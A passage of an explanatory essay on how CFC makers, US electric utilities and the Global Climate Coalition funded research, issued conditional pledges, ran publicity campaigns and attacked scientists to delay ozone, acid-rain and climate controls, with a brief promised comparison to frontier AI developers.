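# Industry campaigns that disputed scientific evidence to delay international controls: CFCs, acid rain, climate and the comparison with AI

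## The three campaigns and the treaties they opposed

Between 1974 and 2002, companies in three industries disputed the scientific evidence behind proposed international limits on their products or emissions. Manufacturers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a group of industrial chemicals, challenged the finding that CFCs destroy the ozone layer. Electric utilities in the United States challenged the case for cutting the emissions that cause acid rain. The Global Climate Coalition (GCC), a US-based business lobby, opposed binding limits on greenhouse gases from 1989 until it disbanded in 2002. Governments eventually agreed on binding limits in all three cases, although the United States never ratified the climate limits. Historians disagree about how long the campaigns delayed these agreements. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now take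 part in debates over controls on their own products, and their conduct can be compared with the three earlier cases.

### Conventions, protocols and ratification

Governments usually built the environmental treaties of this period in two steps. They first agreed a framework convention, which set aims and procedures but no binding limits, and later negotiated a protocol that set the limits. For example, in the Centre for International Law's text of the *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), the member states promise to cooperate in research, observation and the exchange of information, and to take "appropriate measures" against activities that harm the ozone layer. The convention requires no cuts, but Article 8 allows the states' regular conference to adopt protocols. CFCs appear only in an annex, in a list of substances that might alter the ozone layer (Andersen,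 Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*).

A state that signs a treaty is not normally bound by it until it also ratifies it through its own domestic procedure, which in the United States requires a two-thirds vote of the Senate. Most treaties need a minimum number of ratifications before they enter into force, and this can take years. The *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985) entered into force on 22 September 1988, according to WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property. Governments had already signed its first protocol by then.

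An opponent of limits can therefore try to keep numerical limits out of the convention, weaken the protocol, or stop a large country from ratifying. It may even support a convention that has no numerical limits. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022), a history of the GCC, reports that the coalition urged the Senate to approve the climate convention in 1992, after negotiators had left out binding cuts.

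### CFCs and the ozone layer

CFCs are stable, non-flammable and low in toxicity, which made them useful in refrigerators, foams, solvents and spray cans. Annual sales of CFC aerosol cans had reached 2.3 billion by 1968, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*, a teaching resource. In June 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued in the journal *Nature* that this stability made CFCs dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits chlorine atoms off them. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a free oxygen atom, and can then destroy another ozone molecule. Molina and Rowland estimated that the two most common CFCs would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere. Thinner ozone lets more ultraviolet radiation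 reach the ground, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

The chemical companies that made CFCs and the industries that used them would bear the cost of controls. DuPont, in the United States, was the largest producer, and ICI in Britain and Atochem in France were also major producers. Users ranged from small firms servicing refrigerators to electronics manufacturers. From 1980 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a US lobby of producers and users, represented them. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* describes an industry that at first opposed the hypothesis that CFCs deplete ozone and tried to discredit its scientific basis, and that remained united against international limits until DuPont supported them in 1986.

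American regulators banned non-essential aerosol uses in 1978, and Canada and Sweden also acted early, but most of Europe went on using CFC sprays. Thirty-four countries agreed the Vienna Convention in March 1985. Twenty-four countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Its limits, in the UK Treaty Series' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), came in stages:

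- From mid-1989, each party had to hold its consumption of the main CFCs at or below the 1986 level.
- From July 1993, consumption could not exceed 80% of the 1986 level.
- From July 1998, it could not exceed 50%, unless a large majority of the parties decided otherwise.

Similar limits applied to production, with some allowances. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay compliance by ten years. Parties also had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty, so countries that stayed out lost those export markets. Andersen and colleagues, one of whom worked at the protocol's secretariat, call the first controls "meagre" but credit the trade rules with giving the treaty immediate force. Later amendments made the treaty much stricter.

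### Acid rain

Burning coal and oil releases sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which turn into acids in the air. The acids fall as rain, snow or dry particles, often in another state or country, and can acidify lakes and damage forests. Fossil-fuelled power plants were the main American source, according to the US Energy Information Administration's report *Electric Utility Phase I Acid Rain Compliance Strategies*.

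Utilities that burned high-sulphur coal stood to pay the most, along with the mines that supplied them and, through electricity bills, their customers. Interests differed within the industry, however. The legal study *Acid Rain Controls* describes western states that did not want to share the cost of cleaning up the Midwest, and coal producers whose interests depended on how much sulphur their reserves contained. Natural gas companies stood to gain. The Edison Electric Institute was the main group representing the utilities. The Center for American Progress (2014), an advocacy group on the other side of the argument, describes it as the lobbying arm of the investor-owned companies. Citizens for Sensible Control of Acid Rain operated from 1983 to 1991 on money from coal and electricity companies, including Peabody Holding and Southern Company, according to the page of that name on Global Energy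 Monitor's wiki, which campaigners run.

The framework for acid rain was older than the one for ozone. European and North American governments adopted the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution at Geneva in November 1979. The Helsinki Protocol of July 1985 added a requirement that each party cut its annual sulphur emissions, or the amount that crossed its borders, by at least 30% from the 1980 level by 1993. It entered into force in September 1987, after the sixteenth ratification. The signature pages in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on long-range transboundary air pollution* (1985) include Canada and the Soviet Union but neither the United States nor Britain. All 21 parties met the target, and together they cut their sulphur emissions by more than half by 1993, according to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties. These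 figures do not show how much of the cut the protocol caused, since governments that already planned reductions were the most likely to sign.

Bills in Washington to limit sulphur dioxide repeatedly ended in stalemate in the mid-1980s, as Abbott's *Acid rain and the Clean Air Act* reported at the time. Controls became law in November 1990 through amendments to the Clean Air Act. The United States accepted an international commitment to cut sulphur dioxide only after this, when it signed the Air Quality Agreement with Canada on 13 March 1991, more than ten years after the two governments had signed a memorandum of intent on the problem. The agreement took effect on signature, according to ECOLEX's *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America* (1991). Both countries undertook to reduce sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides. Canada agreed to hold sulphur dioxide in its seven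 easternmost provinces to 2.3 million tonnes a year by 1994, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada-US air quality agreement*. The American commitments relied on the newly amended Clean Air Act.

### Climate and the Global Climate Coalition

Burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases to the atmosphere, where they trap heat. In 1988 governments created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science for them. Its first assessment, in 1990, left open whether people had already changed the climate, but the second, in December 1995, found that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate". Limits on emissions would affect companies that sold fossil fuels or burned a lot of them, a much wider range of businesses than the makers of CFCs.

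The National Association of Manufacturers, a general US business lobby, set up the Global Climate Coalition in June 1989 with sixteen member organisations. Brulle, following earlier research, traces the decision to the climate scientist James Hansen's testimony to Congress in the summer of 1988, which alarmed industry, and to the Montreal Protocol, which had just imposed mandatory cuts on chemical companies. A representative of DuPont, which had been involved in the ozone dispute, gave the coalition's first testimony to Congress in July 1989.

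By then the GCC listed 43 members, a mix of companies and trade associations. Membership peaked at 79 in June 1991, then ranged from 45 to 70 until the GCC reorganised to include only trade associations. Utilities made up about 22% of the membership on average, and coal, steel and rail together made up about the same share. Oil and gas accounted for 15%, though the American Petroleum Institute brought in all the major oil companies from the start. Chemicals and transport had 12% each. Brulle compiled these shares from lists in congressional testimony and press reports, and filled gaps of up to two years by inference. The shares are based on the number of members, and he says nobody knows how power was distributed inside the coalition.

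The GCC's budget was modest for a lobby of its reach. In 1994 companies paid between $2,500 and $10,000 each in dues. Annual income rose from just over $400,000 that year to $1.7 million in 1997, the year of the Kyoto negotiations, when spending passed $2 million. The GCC's tax filings record $8.3 million in spending for 1994 to 2001. That total excludes the first five years, when the manufacturers' association paid the bills and no separate accounts were kept. It also excludes the Global Climate Information Project, which the GCC and several trade associations formed in September 1997 to run a $13 million publicity campaign against the Kyoto Protocol. That campaign alone cost more than the GCC's recorded total, so $8.3 million understates what industry spent.

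The 1992 climate convention contained no binding emissions cuts. The US Senate approved it by voice vote that October, and it entered into force in March 1994. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in December 1997, required developed countries to bring their emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels by 2012 and set no limits for developing countries. President Clinton never submitted it to the Senate. The Bush administration withdrew from it in March 2001, and the GCC announced in January 2002 that it was disbanding.

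### The dates side by side

| | CFCs and ozone | Acid rain | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 1974 (Molina and Rowland) | 1974 (article in *Science*) | By 1968, to US utilities; 1988, Hansen's testimony |
| First official assessment | 1975 (US National Academy of Sciences and Department of Transportation) | 1984 at the latest (US Office of Technology Assessment) | 1990 (IPCC) |
| Framework convention | 1985 (Vienna) | 1979 (Geneva) | 1992 |
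| Binding limit | 1987 (Montreal Protocol) | 1985 (Helsinki Protocol); 1991 (US-Canada agreement) | 1997 (Kyoto Protocol) |
| Main holdout | Most European governments, until 1987 | United States, until 1990 | United States |

In some cases, which warning counts as the first is a matter of choice. Researchers at Hubbard Brook, a forest research site in New Hampshire, found acid rain in 1963 and brought it to public attention in 1974, according to bleu255's *1982 Edison Electric Institute advertisement Washington Post*, a personal web page that relies on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. The 1968 date for climate comes from *Utilities Knew* (2021), a report on industry documents by the Energy and Policy Institute, a campaign group.

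The time between each warning and the limit that followed includes time scientists needed to check the claim and diplomats needed to bargain, so not all of it was delay caused by the campaign. That delay is the time between when governments would have agreed a control without the campaign and when they did agree it, which can only be estimated. The bottom row also shows that a strong lobby did not always go with a reluctant government. The United States had an organised CFC lobby but still pressed for a comprehensive treaty in the early to mid-1980s, while Europe resisted.

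### Telling honest doubt from a campaign

Each dispute began with real uncertainty, which companies were entitled to point out. Falkner calls the CFC hypothesis "highly contested" in its early years. In May 1985 British scientists reported the seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica and blamed CFCs, though they had no proof of the cause, as Andersen and colleagues concede. On acid rain, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, wrote that its analysis could not give an unambiguous answer. Its advisory panel included university scientists as well as members from the Edison Electric Institute and the utilities' research institute. A later article from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, concluded from the government's ten-year research programme that damage was negligible for crops and modest for some lakes and streams. A utility executive who made the same point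 about crops had some basis for it.

A campaign departs from honest doubt when its members say in public what their own experts reject, or when they ask for proof that no feasible study could give. The GCC did the first from December 1995, when it kept calling the science too uncertain after its own scientists had contradicted this in an internal paper. The second can arise with CFCs because the gases take years to rise into the stratosphere and then persist for decades, so some further ozone loss is unavoidable by the time anyone can measure the first. A company could fairly ask for better measurements of chlorine at high altitude before governments acted, but if it asked to see the ozone loss itself, it was asking for evidence that could only arrive too late to prevent the harm.

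The Energy and Policy Institute reports that scientists had begun to warn US utilities about carbon dioxide by 1968, and that the industry's own organizations paid for climate research in the 1970s and early 1980s. This is good evidence that utilities took the question seriously, but it does not establish that their experts had reached a firm conclusion which the companies later denied. Showing that would require a record of an internal finding and a later public statement contradicting it. Internal papers tend to surface unevenly, through lawsuits and archives, so a company with no damaging memo on record may have been honest or may have kept its files closed.

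The campaigns used four tactics. Companies paid for research and asked governments to wait for the results. They disputed the findings in public and attacked the scientists behind them. They forecast high costs, and they tried to influence governments' negotiating positions. Brulle divides the GCC's work a little differently and counts public relations separately, but the GCC's advertising mostly made claims about science or cost. Forecasting costs and lobbying negotiators don't require false statements about the science, so a firm that did only those things could oppose a treaty without failing the test.

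## Paying for research and asking governments to wait for it

A company that pays for research in order to postpone controls usually funds scientists whom regulators respect, promises an answer within a few years, and asks governments not to impose controls until the answer arrives. If the answer is still incomplete when the time is up, the company usually asks for more time. The research can be good and the request sincere, but making controls wait for the research still causes delay, since a government could instead impose limits first and loosen them if the research showed that the product was safe.

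From 1975 to the mid-1980s, CFC producers paid for research and asked governments to wait for the results. Electric utilities in the United States and Britain did the same on acid rain.

### The Fluorocarbon Program Panel

The CFC makers began their research before anyone had accused them of harm. In July 1972 DuPont invited manufacturers worldwide to a seminar on the ecology of fluorocarbons, an older name for CFCs. DuPont pointed out in the invitation that nearly a billion pounds of the chemicals were escaping into the air each year, and that it would be prudent to find out what they did there. Fifteen companies came and agreed to pay for a joint programme, according to *Effect of Chlorofluorocarbons on the Atmosphere* (Block, Magid and Ward, 1985), the industry's own summary of the work. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the US industry's trade body, administered the programme, and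 the Fluorocarbon Program Panel, a committee of the companies, directed it.

The first projects came close to discovering the ozone problem. Richard Ward, a DuPont researcher, described them in *The Future of Fluorocarbons* (1976), a talk to the perfume and cosmetics trade. James Lovelock, at the University of Reading, found CFCs in air far from any source, in amounts not much below the total industry had released. Another chemist, in Montreal, showed that the energetic ultraviolet light in the stratosphere could break CFCs apart and free their chlorine. Early in 1974 the industry expected this chlorine to turn into chloride and return harmlessly to the oceans, but Molina and Rowland's paper that June contradicted this.

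The companies then expanded the programme. By June 1985 the panel had reviewed about 580 proposals and committed $16.9 million to projects, or $18.3 million including administration. The largest share, $5.4 million, went to atmospheric measurements, and $4.1 million went to computer modelling and miscellaneous projects. Nineteen manufacturers from North America, Europe, Japan and Australia were funding the programme by then.

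Other accounts give smaller sums. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of DuPont's strategy, put the industry's contribution at $3 million to $5 million. Ward reported over $1.5 million for 1975 and more than $5 million for the first three years. These figures mostly cover different periods, so they conflict less than they seem to. DuPont's own spending on atmospheric science averaged about $1 million a year in the first decade, but it is unclear how much of this went through the panel. The panel expected to commit $1.8 million in 1985. Maxwell and Briscoe describe CFCs as a billion-dollar-a-year product, so the joint research cost the industry less than 0.2% of sales.

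Each company had one vote on the panel, so the sponsors chose the projects. Independent reviewers assessed the results later, when the scientists submitted them to journals, and the panel's list of publications fills more than 25 pages. This arrangement protected individual results from the sponsors' influence better than it protected the choice of questions. A sponsor could favour projects that might show the problem to be smaller, such as searches for processes that remove CFCs before they reach the stratosphere.

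The panel did fund projects of that kind, but several produced results that went against the industry's case. Ward had said in 1976 that scientists were reconsidering the higher oxides of chlorine, which might take chlorine out of the ozone-destroying cycle. John Birks, funded by the panel at the University of Illinois, measured the reactions and found them far too slow to matter. In its paper for a United Nations committee, *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory* (1981), the panel suggested that one of the main CFCs might last only half as long in the air as the models assumed, perhaps because it broke down on desert sand. The panel itself reported in *Recent Research Results and Future Directions* (1986) that five years of measurements had since given a lifetime of 75 years, the same as in the models.

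The programme contributed to atmospheric chemistry by paying for more accurate measurements of reaction rates, instruments that measured chlorine compounds in the stratosphere, and flights that compared rival instruments. It also gave the industry standing with governments. According to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the Chemical Manufacturers Association attended the November 1979 meeting of the UN committee on the ozone layer in Paris, alongside national delegations and UN agencies.

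### DuPont's request for time and its conditional pledge

DuPont asked for a delay of two to three years while scientists resolved the uncertainties. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Environment & Public Resources Committee Minutes* (1975) record one such request, by Clark Coffman of DuPont on 30 April. He also told the committee that DuPont would voluntarily withdraw the products if the studies showed they harmed the ozone.

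This was a conditional pledge, a public promise to stop if specified evidence of harm appeared. DuPont repeated it in a *New York Times* advertisement on 30 June 1975, which the campaign group Greenpeace quotes in *Du Pont*, a hostile account of the company. DuPont said that if reputable evidence showed that some CFCs caused a health hazard by depleting ozone, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds". Maxwell and Briscoe quote another version from that year, which mentioned a significant threat to "health or the environment".

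DuPont's condition in Nevada was harm to ozone, which scientists could in principle establish from the chemistry. The condition in the advertisement was a hazard to health, which also required showing that thinner ozone would cause human disease. No version of the promise specified who would judge the evidence, how much ozone loss would count, or when the decision would be made, so DuPont kept control over when the promise took effect. Frontier AI developers have also made conditional pledges, which raise the same question of who judges the evidence.

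Ward also argued that waiting would do little harm. He said calculations showed that if governments delayed action until 1978, worldwide CFC use would deplete ozone by at most an extra 0.5%, in the mid-1980s, and ozone would then recover. American aerosols alone accounted for just over 0.1%. Since ozone naturally thins towards the equator, he compared this to moving about eight miles south. The argument was sound for a single delay that ended in 1978, but much weaker for repeated delays, because a company could use it again each time. At the same rate, five two-year delays would destroy about 2.5% of ozone, and the recovery would not begin until the last delay ended.

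The industry also backed a federal bill that would have required a finding of probable harm before any restriction, and it opposed state bans. Ward argued that only the federal government had the expertise for a sound assessment.

Government bodies partly agreed to wait. In June 1975 a federal task force found legitimate cause for concern but postponed the decision on controls until the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, had reported. The academy's report was due in April 1976, but new work on the compound chlorine nitrate delayed it. The academy published its report in September, confirming the theory and advising that regulation be postponed, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a university chronology.

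This first delay was short. In October 1976 the Food and Drug Administration and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to phase out CFC sprays. The EPA's head explained in the agency's *Statement at a Public Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons* that it had to start at once because final rules would take up to two years, which was as long as the academy had allowed. The ban on non-essential sprays followed in 1978, about three years after DuPont had asked for a delay of two to three years. Consumers moved faster. Johnson Wax dropped CFCs in June 1975, and other large brands followed.

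### Why waiting looked justified for a time

The more important delay began in 1980, when the EPA proposed extending controls to refrigeration, foams and solvents. The academy had just published its highest estimate of eventual ozone loss, about 16%. New laboratory measurements then lowered the estimate, as the panel's papers and Maxwell and Briscoe's study show.

| Date | Who published the estimate | Eventual ozone loss from CFCs |
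|---|---|---|
| 1979 | National Academy of Sciences | About 16% (16.5% in the panel's citation) |
| 1980 | Model results cited by the panel | About 10% |
| 1981 | Model results cited by the panel | 5–7% |
| 1982–83 | National Academy of Sciences | 2–4% |

Models calculated these losses for the distant future, assuming that CFC releases continued at a steady rate. The estimates fell because researchers found that several reactions removed hydroxyl, a reactive fragment of water, faster than they had thought. Hydroxyl frees chlorine from the harmless compounds that store it, so less hydroxyl meant less active chlorine and a smaller loss. The academy, which had no product to defend, adopted the lower numbers. Companies that called the science unsettled in 1982 were right, and a regulator who relied on the best available estimate had reason to feel less urgency.

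Three groups of statisticians, at Wisconsin, Princeton and DuPont, looked for a trend in ozone readings from the 1970s and found slight increases that could easily have been due to chance. The panel's 1981 paper concluded that such analyses could detect a change as small as 1–2% in a decade. The panel wrote that this "allows regulatory decisions to be delayed" until either the theory could give confident predictions or the instruments showed a significant loss.

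This made measured damage one of the two conditions for acting, even though CFCs persist for decades. If a CFC has a lifetime of 75 years, more than a third of the amount in the air on the day of detection would still be there 75 years later. The panel's method also looked for a change in the global average, so it could miss a large loss confined to one region and one season.

The companies' other research slowed at the same time. DuPont began looking for substitutes in the mid-1970s, and Ward reported that its chemists had reformulated all the major aerosol products with alternative propellants. The company spent about $3 million to $4 million a year on substitutes in the later 1970s, around twice what the whole panel expected to commit to atmospheric research in 1985. It withdrew this funding in the early 1980s. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the company explained that customers would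 not pay more for substitutes while CFCs remained on sale. This was probably true, but it meant that the industry would have no replacements ready to sell when new evidence of harm appeared. Asking governments to wait for the science therefore also delayed the work that would make controls cheaper.

In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s, a loss no model had predicted. On 1 June the panel issued the twenty-first revision of its research summary, first published in September 1975. The industry had asked governments to wait two or three years, and ten years later Block and colleagues used the summary to restate the industry's position that the theory deserved serious concern, that any consensus must rest on measurements and "not theory alone", and that there was still time for more experiments without significant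 risk.

The panel's February 1986 report still forecast little change in total ozone over the next few decades, but it also reported a decline at 38 to 43 kilometres up, where the models predicted chlorine would have its largest percentage effect. Ozone there had fallen by about 0.3% a year between 1970 and 1981, a statistically significant decline. The panel published this adverse result rather than hiding it, but the industry gave more weight to the global total, which had not clearly changed.

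The panel was funding research closely related to the reason the models had missed the Antarctic loss. Roger Atkinson, at the University of California, Riverside, had a grant to measure how chlorine nitrate reacts with water vapour and with hydrogen chloride. Solid surfaces seemed to speed up both reactions strongly, so he planned to use large chambers to reduce interference from the walls. The panel reported in 1986 that the reactions were too slow to matter in the gas alone. Researchers later found that they run quickly on the particles of polar clouds, where they release the chlorine that destroys ozone in the Antarctic spring. Atkinson's design suited the question he was asking, and other modellers also left out the surface reactions. But the policy of waiting until the theory was complete was based on the assumption that any surprise would arrive slowly.

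### The utilities' research on acid rain

American electricity companies founded the Electric Power Research Institute in 1972 as a non-profit to carry out research for the whole industry. In the late 1970s its Sulfate Regional Experiment tracked sulphur pollution across the eastern United States with ground stations and aircraft. It helped to show that the pollution spread across the region instead of staying near the power plants.

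The institute also studied three lakes in the Adirondack Mountains of New York that received similar acid rain but differed greatly in acidity, mainly because of the soil around them. Where rain seeped through deep soil, minerals neutralised the acid before it reached the lake, but where the soil was thin, the acid ran straight in. Ralph Perhac, who led the institute's environmental research, concluded that something other than rain was responsible for the acidity. Scientists who favoured controls could use the same result to explain why some lakes were more vulnerable to the rain than others. Both interpretations fit the data. Differences in soil explain why one lake is more acidic than its neighbour, but the case for cutting emissions depends on what happens to a vulnerable lake when the acid increases.

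The research institute's work was useful, and its scientists published much of it. The request to wait came mainly from the utilities and their lobby, the Edison Electric Institute. This helped the research institute keep its scientific reputation, while the lobbyists could cite its unfinished studies as a reason not to legislate.

In 1980 Congress created the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP), a ten-year research effort that cost about $500 million. The government, not industry, funded it, but its timetable suited the opponents of controls. The Reagan administration argued through most of the 1980s that limits on sulphur should wait for more research.

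NAPAP's interim assessment, in September 1987, suggested that acid rain had damaged few lakes and that the damage would not grow much in the coming decades. Many scientists and the Canadian government objected. Its summary counted a lake as acidic only below pH 5, although some fish and the small animals they eat begin to disappear at around pH 6. The lake survey behind it also left out lakes smaller than four hectares. Critics said the summary was more reassuring than the detailed chapters. NAPAP's director, J. Laurence Kulp, resigned soon afterwards, and his successor promised a fuller account.

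The later results showed that about 4% of the lakes in the surveyed regions were acidic, which supported those who thought the alarm exaggerated. But acid deposition was the main cause in about three-quarters of those lakes, which contradicted the claim that natural processes explained most of the damage. Congress passed the 1990 sulphur limits before the final integrated assessment appeared. The ten-year programme had been a reason to wait, but its conclusions had little effect on the decision.

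### The Surface Waters Acidification Programme

In Britain the sponsors gave up more control over the research. In September 1983 the Central Electricity Generating Board and the National Coal Board, both state-owned, offered £5 million for a study of why lakes and streams in Norway and Sweden were losing their fish, which the Scandinavians blamed partly on British power stations. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, managed the money with the Norwegian and Swedish academies, under the direction of the meteorologist John Mason. This gave the findings more authority than a programme run by the boards could have had, but the boards could not choose the research questions or withhold the results.

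The timing suited the government, which was refusing to join the 30% cut in sulphur emissions that other European countries were preparing. Ministers could say that British money was paying for the best available research and that it made sense to wait for the results.

One of the main methods used diatoms, microscopic algae whose glassy shells survive in mud. Different species live in water of different acidity, so researchers could identify the shells in each layer of a sediment core from a lake bed and work out how acidic the lake had been when that layer formed. The records showed that vulnerable lakes had become more acidic since the mid-nineteenth century, as industry grew. Soot from burning coal and oil increased in the same sediments. Changes in land use could not explain the pattern, although conifer plantations made the problem worse in some places. The programme presented its final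 results in London in March 1990 and confirmed that acid deposition was the main cause.

Britain had changed course well before then. In September 1986 the government approved equipment to remove sulphur at three large power stations, after the electricity board had come to accept that its emissions were contributing to the damage. In 1988 Britain accepted a European Community law requiring it to cut sulphur dioxide from large plants by 60% by 2003. Both the research and Norwegian diplomatic pressure contributed to the change. If the boards had hoped that the programme would justify waiting until 1990, it did not, because their own experts accepted the evidence as it came in.

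### When the results go against the sponsor

The tactic depends on the science remaining unsettled. Once a sponsor has said that it will follow the science, it has more difficulty dismissing an adverse result, particularly if it paid for the work or helped to choose the scientists. DuPont faced this problem in 1988. On 22 February three US senators asked the company to honour its pledge from the 1970s. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied on 4 March that DuPont stood by the pledge but the evidence did not yet show a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. Within two weeks an international panel of scientists, including a DuPont researcher, reported that ozone had fallen by as much as 3% since 1969 over populated parts of the United States and Europe. DuPont announced before the end of March that it would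 stop making CFCs.

The pledge gave the senators a standard to hold DuPont to, but it took thirteen years to have this effect. DuPont had also begun to support international limits in 1986, partly for commercial reasons, so the pledge was not the only cause of its decision.

US utilities made no comparable promise about climate change, and they responded differently to similar evidence. From 1982 the Electric Power Research Institute helped pay for Charles Keeling's measurements of carbon dioxide in the air, according to the Energy and Policy Institute. In 1988 the research institute acknowledged a growing scientific consensus that the greenhouse effect was real. A year later, utilities were among the companies that joined the Global Climate Coalition, which could dispute existing research rather than wait for more.

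## Disputing the findings in public and attacking the scientists

A company can dispute research in public much faster and more cheaply than it can do research of its own. Campaigners usually start with questions that scientists have not yet answered. They find someone with academic credentials to raise those questions and pay for advertisements or press coverage that exaggerate the gaps in the evidence. When one finding threatens to settle the dispute, they may attack the scientist who produced it.

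The Global Climate Coalition (GCC) disputed climate science by focusing on topics where scientists were uncertain. Porter Womeldorff of Illinois Power, an electric utility, gave the coalition's Science and Technology Assessment Committee, which was staffed by member companies, a list of these topics and arranged for write-ups of each, according to the Climate Investigations Center's *The Global Climate Coalition* (2019). That report, by a campaign group, is based on documents from lawsuits, archives and public-records requests. The topics were climate models, sea level, the sun's variability, carbon dioxide and the temperature record, and the GCC concentrated on them for the next five years. Scientists did disagree about details of each, so the GCC was partly right, but its list left out how much the same scientists agreed on.

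### DuPont's advertisements and the aerosol campaign

Molina and Rowland's paper drew little reaction until September 1974, when they held a press conference at a chemists' meeting in Atlantic City. Rowland warned that a tenth of the ozone layer could disappear within 50 years. DuPont and the manufacturers' association called the theory "purely speculative", and the companies suggested that natural causes such as volcanoes probably explained any loss, according to *Ozone Warning*, a 1988 Los Angeles Times profile of Rowland.

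In 1975 DuPont bought full-page newspaper advertisements. *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, an obituary of Rowland from the environmental campaign group EIA, quotes one in which the company said it wanted the ozone question answered "one way or another". DuPont asked for more facts before "a valuable industry is hypothesized out of existence". The request had some basis, because nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone and chemists were still revising the reaction rates. But the word "hypothesized" made the finding sound less tested than it was, since several research groups had by then repeated the calculation and their results agreed within a factor of about two.

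DuPont's leaders may have been less open-minded than the advertisement suggested. The meteorologist Jeffrey Masters, in *The Skeptics vs. the Ozone Hole*, reports that the company's chairman dismissed the theory that July as "a science fiction tale" and "utter nonsense", citing the trade magazine *Chemical Week*. EIA attributes a similar phrase to an unnamed senior official, so it is uncertain who said it. If the chairman did, DuPont was asking the public to wait for evidence when its own head had already rejected the theory.

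Makers of aerosol sprays ran a separate campaign. According to Masters, they issued a press release stressing that ozone destruction was a theory, not a fact, and national newspapers and magazines printed stories that originated with the industry. Headlines repeated the campaign's image of Chicken Little, the character who thinks the sky is falling. Makovsky, a publicist, later said the aim was to buy time for the industry to find another propellant. The notes to *The Parrot and the Igloo*, a book on climate denial, quote him as claiming that without the campaign "the ban would have come a lot sooner". Makovsky had an obvious motive to exaggerate the campaign's success, but less reason to invent its aim, which contradicts the industry's public explanation that it was waiting for better science.

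The CFC companies also hired Hill & Knowlton, then the world's largest public relations firm, which organised a month-long American speaking tour in 1975 for Richard Scorer, a British professor of theoretical mechanics. Scorer had edited a journal on air pollution and written books on the subject, so audiences had reason to take him seriously. He called Molina and Rowland "doomsayers" and said they had nothing but theories. Molina answered that Scorer was good at attacking but had never published a scientific paper on the question.

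Skepticblog's *Reflections on another environmental debate* (2012) adds that Scorer told audiences in Los Angeles, during a smog alert, that people could not affect the whole atmosphere. The smog alert is a weak rebuttal, because smog is local. According to the same account, the tour lost its credibility when a *Los Angeles Times* reporter exposed Scorer's links to the industry and called him a "hired gun". Both accounts of the tour are second-hand, and both writers are critical of the industry. They agree that the industry backed Scorer, but this does not show that he was insincere. Molina's reply was more useful than the reporter's because it addressed whether Scorer knew the chemistry.

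### The attacks on Rowland

Molina testified at some hearings, but Rowland became the theory's main spokesman and the industry's main target. He told reporters, Congress and half a dozen state legislatures that governments should ban CFCs.

Senator Dale Bumpers, who held hearings on ozone in 1975 and 1976, recalled that the industry tried to make Rowland look like "an oddball" with a crazy scheme. Industry officials followed him to talks, where some asked hostile questions. Professional societies invited him to speak and then quietly withdrew their invitations. In 1975, a CFC industry magazine suggested that competition for research grants was a factor in the politics of ozone, while the CFC makers were themselves giving out grants.

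The best-known smear, that Rowland and Molina were Soviet agents, is also the least certain. Later accounts attribute it to the trade magazine *Aerosol Age*. Andersen and colleagues credit that version to the *Los Angeles Times*, and EIA credits it to the *New York Times*. But a 1988 *Los Angeles Times* profile says that the president of an aerosol company suggested in August 1977 that criticism of CFCs was "orchestrated by the Ministry of Disinformation of the KGB", the Soviet security service. It mentions neither the magazine nor any claim that the two chemists were agents. The magazine may have printed the executive's remark, but the stronger version needs a better source.

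Rowland's career survived the attacks. The National Academy of Sciences elected him in 1978, and ten years later he was managing $800,000 in federal research grants. The attacks seem to have done more damage to his access to officials. After 1978 he noticed that government and industry panels rarely invited him. A senior EPA official confirmed that the agency had come under pressure to leave him out of meetings or to bring in an industry scientist to counter him. Andersen and colleagues also report that the industry tried to discourage federal funding for research likely to find fault with CFCs, and to blacklist academics and students who spoke about policy.

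In March 1988, the month DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, a reporter for a public television news programme planned a discussion with a DuPont representative, an environmental scientist and Rowland. DuPont's public affairs manager, Craig Skaggs, complained that the panel would set environmentalists against business and suggested replacing one of the two scientists with Robert Watson, who had chaired a NASA panel on ozone. The reporter dropped Rowland. Watson was a respected expert, so viewers did not hear worse science. But Rowland had served on the same NASA panel, and Skaggs's description of Watson as a "true, objective scientist" implied that Rowland was not one.

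Industry representatives gave their side to the *Los Angeles Times*. Skaggs denied making some of the remarks the reporter attributed to him, and conceded that Rowland "may have suffered unduly", as people with new ideas often do. Igor Sobolev, a consultant who sat on the industry's research panel, said that Rowland had demanded a ban too early, lost patience with people who disagreed and could be very sarcastic. Kevin Fay, who ran the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, asked whether advocacy had coloured Rowland's scientific judgement. That was a fair question in 1974, when the case rested on a single paper, but by 1976 the National Academy of Sciences had confirmed the theory, and Rowland's opinions about policy were no longer a reason to doubt it.

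### The utilities' advertisement on acid rain

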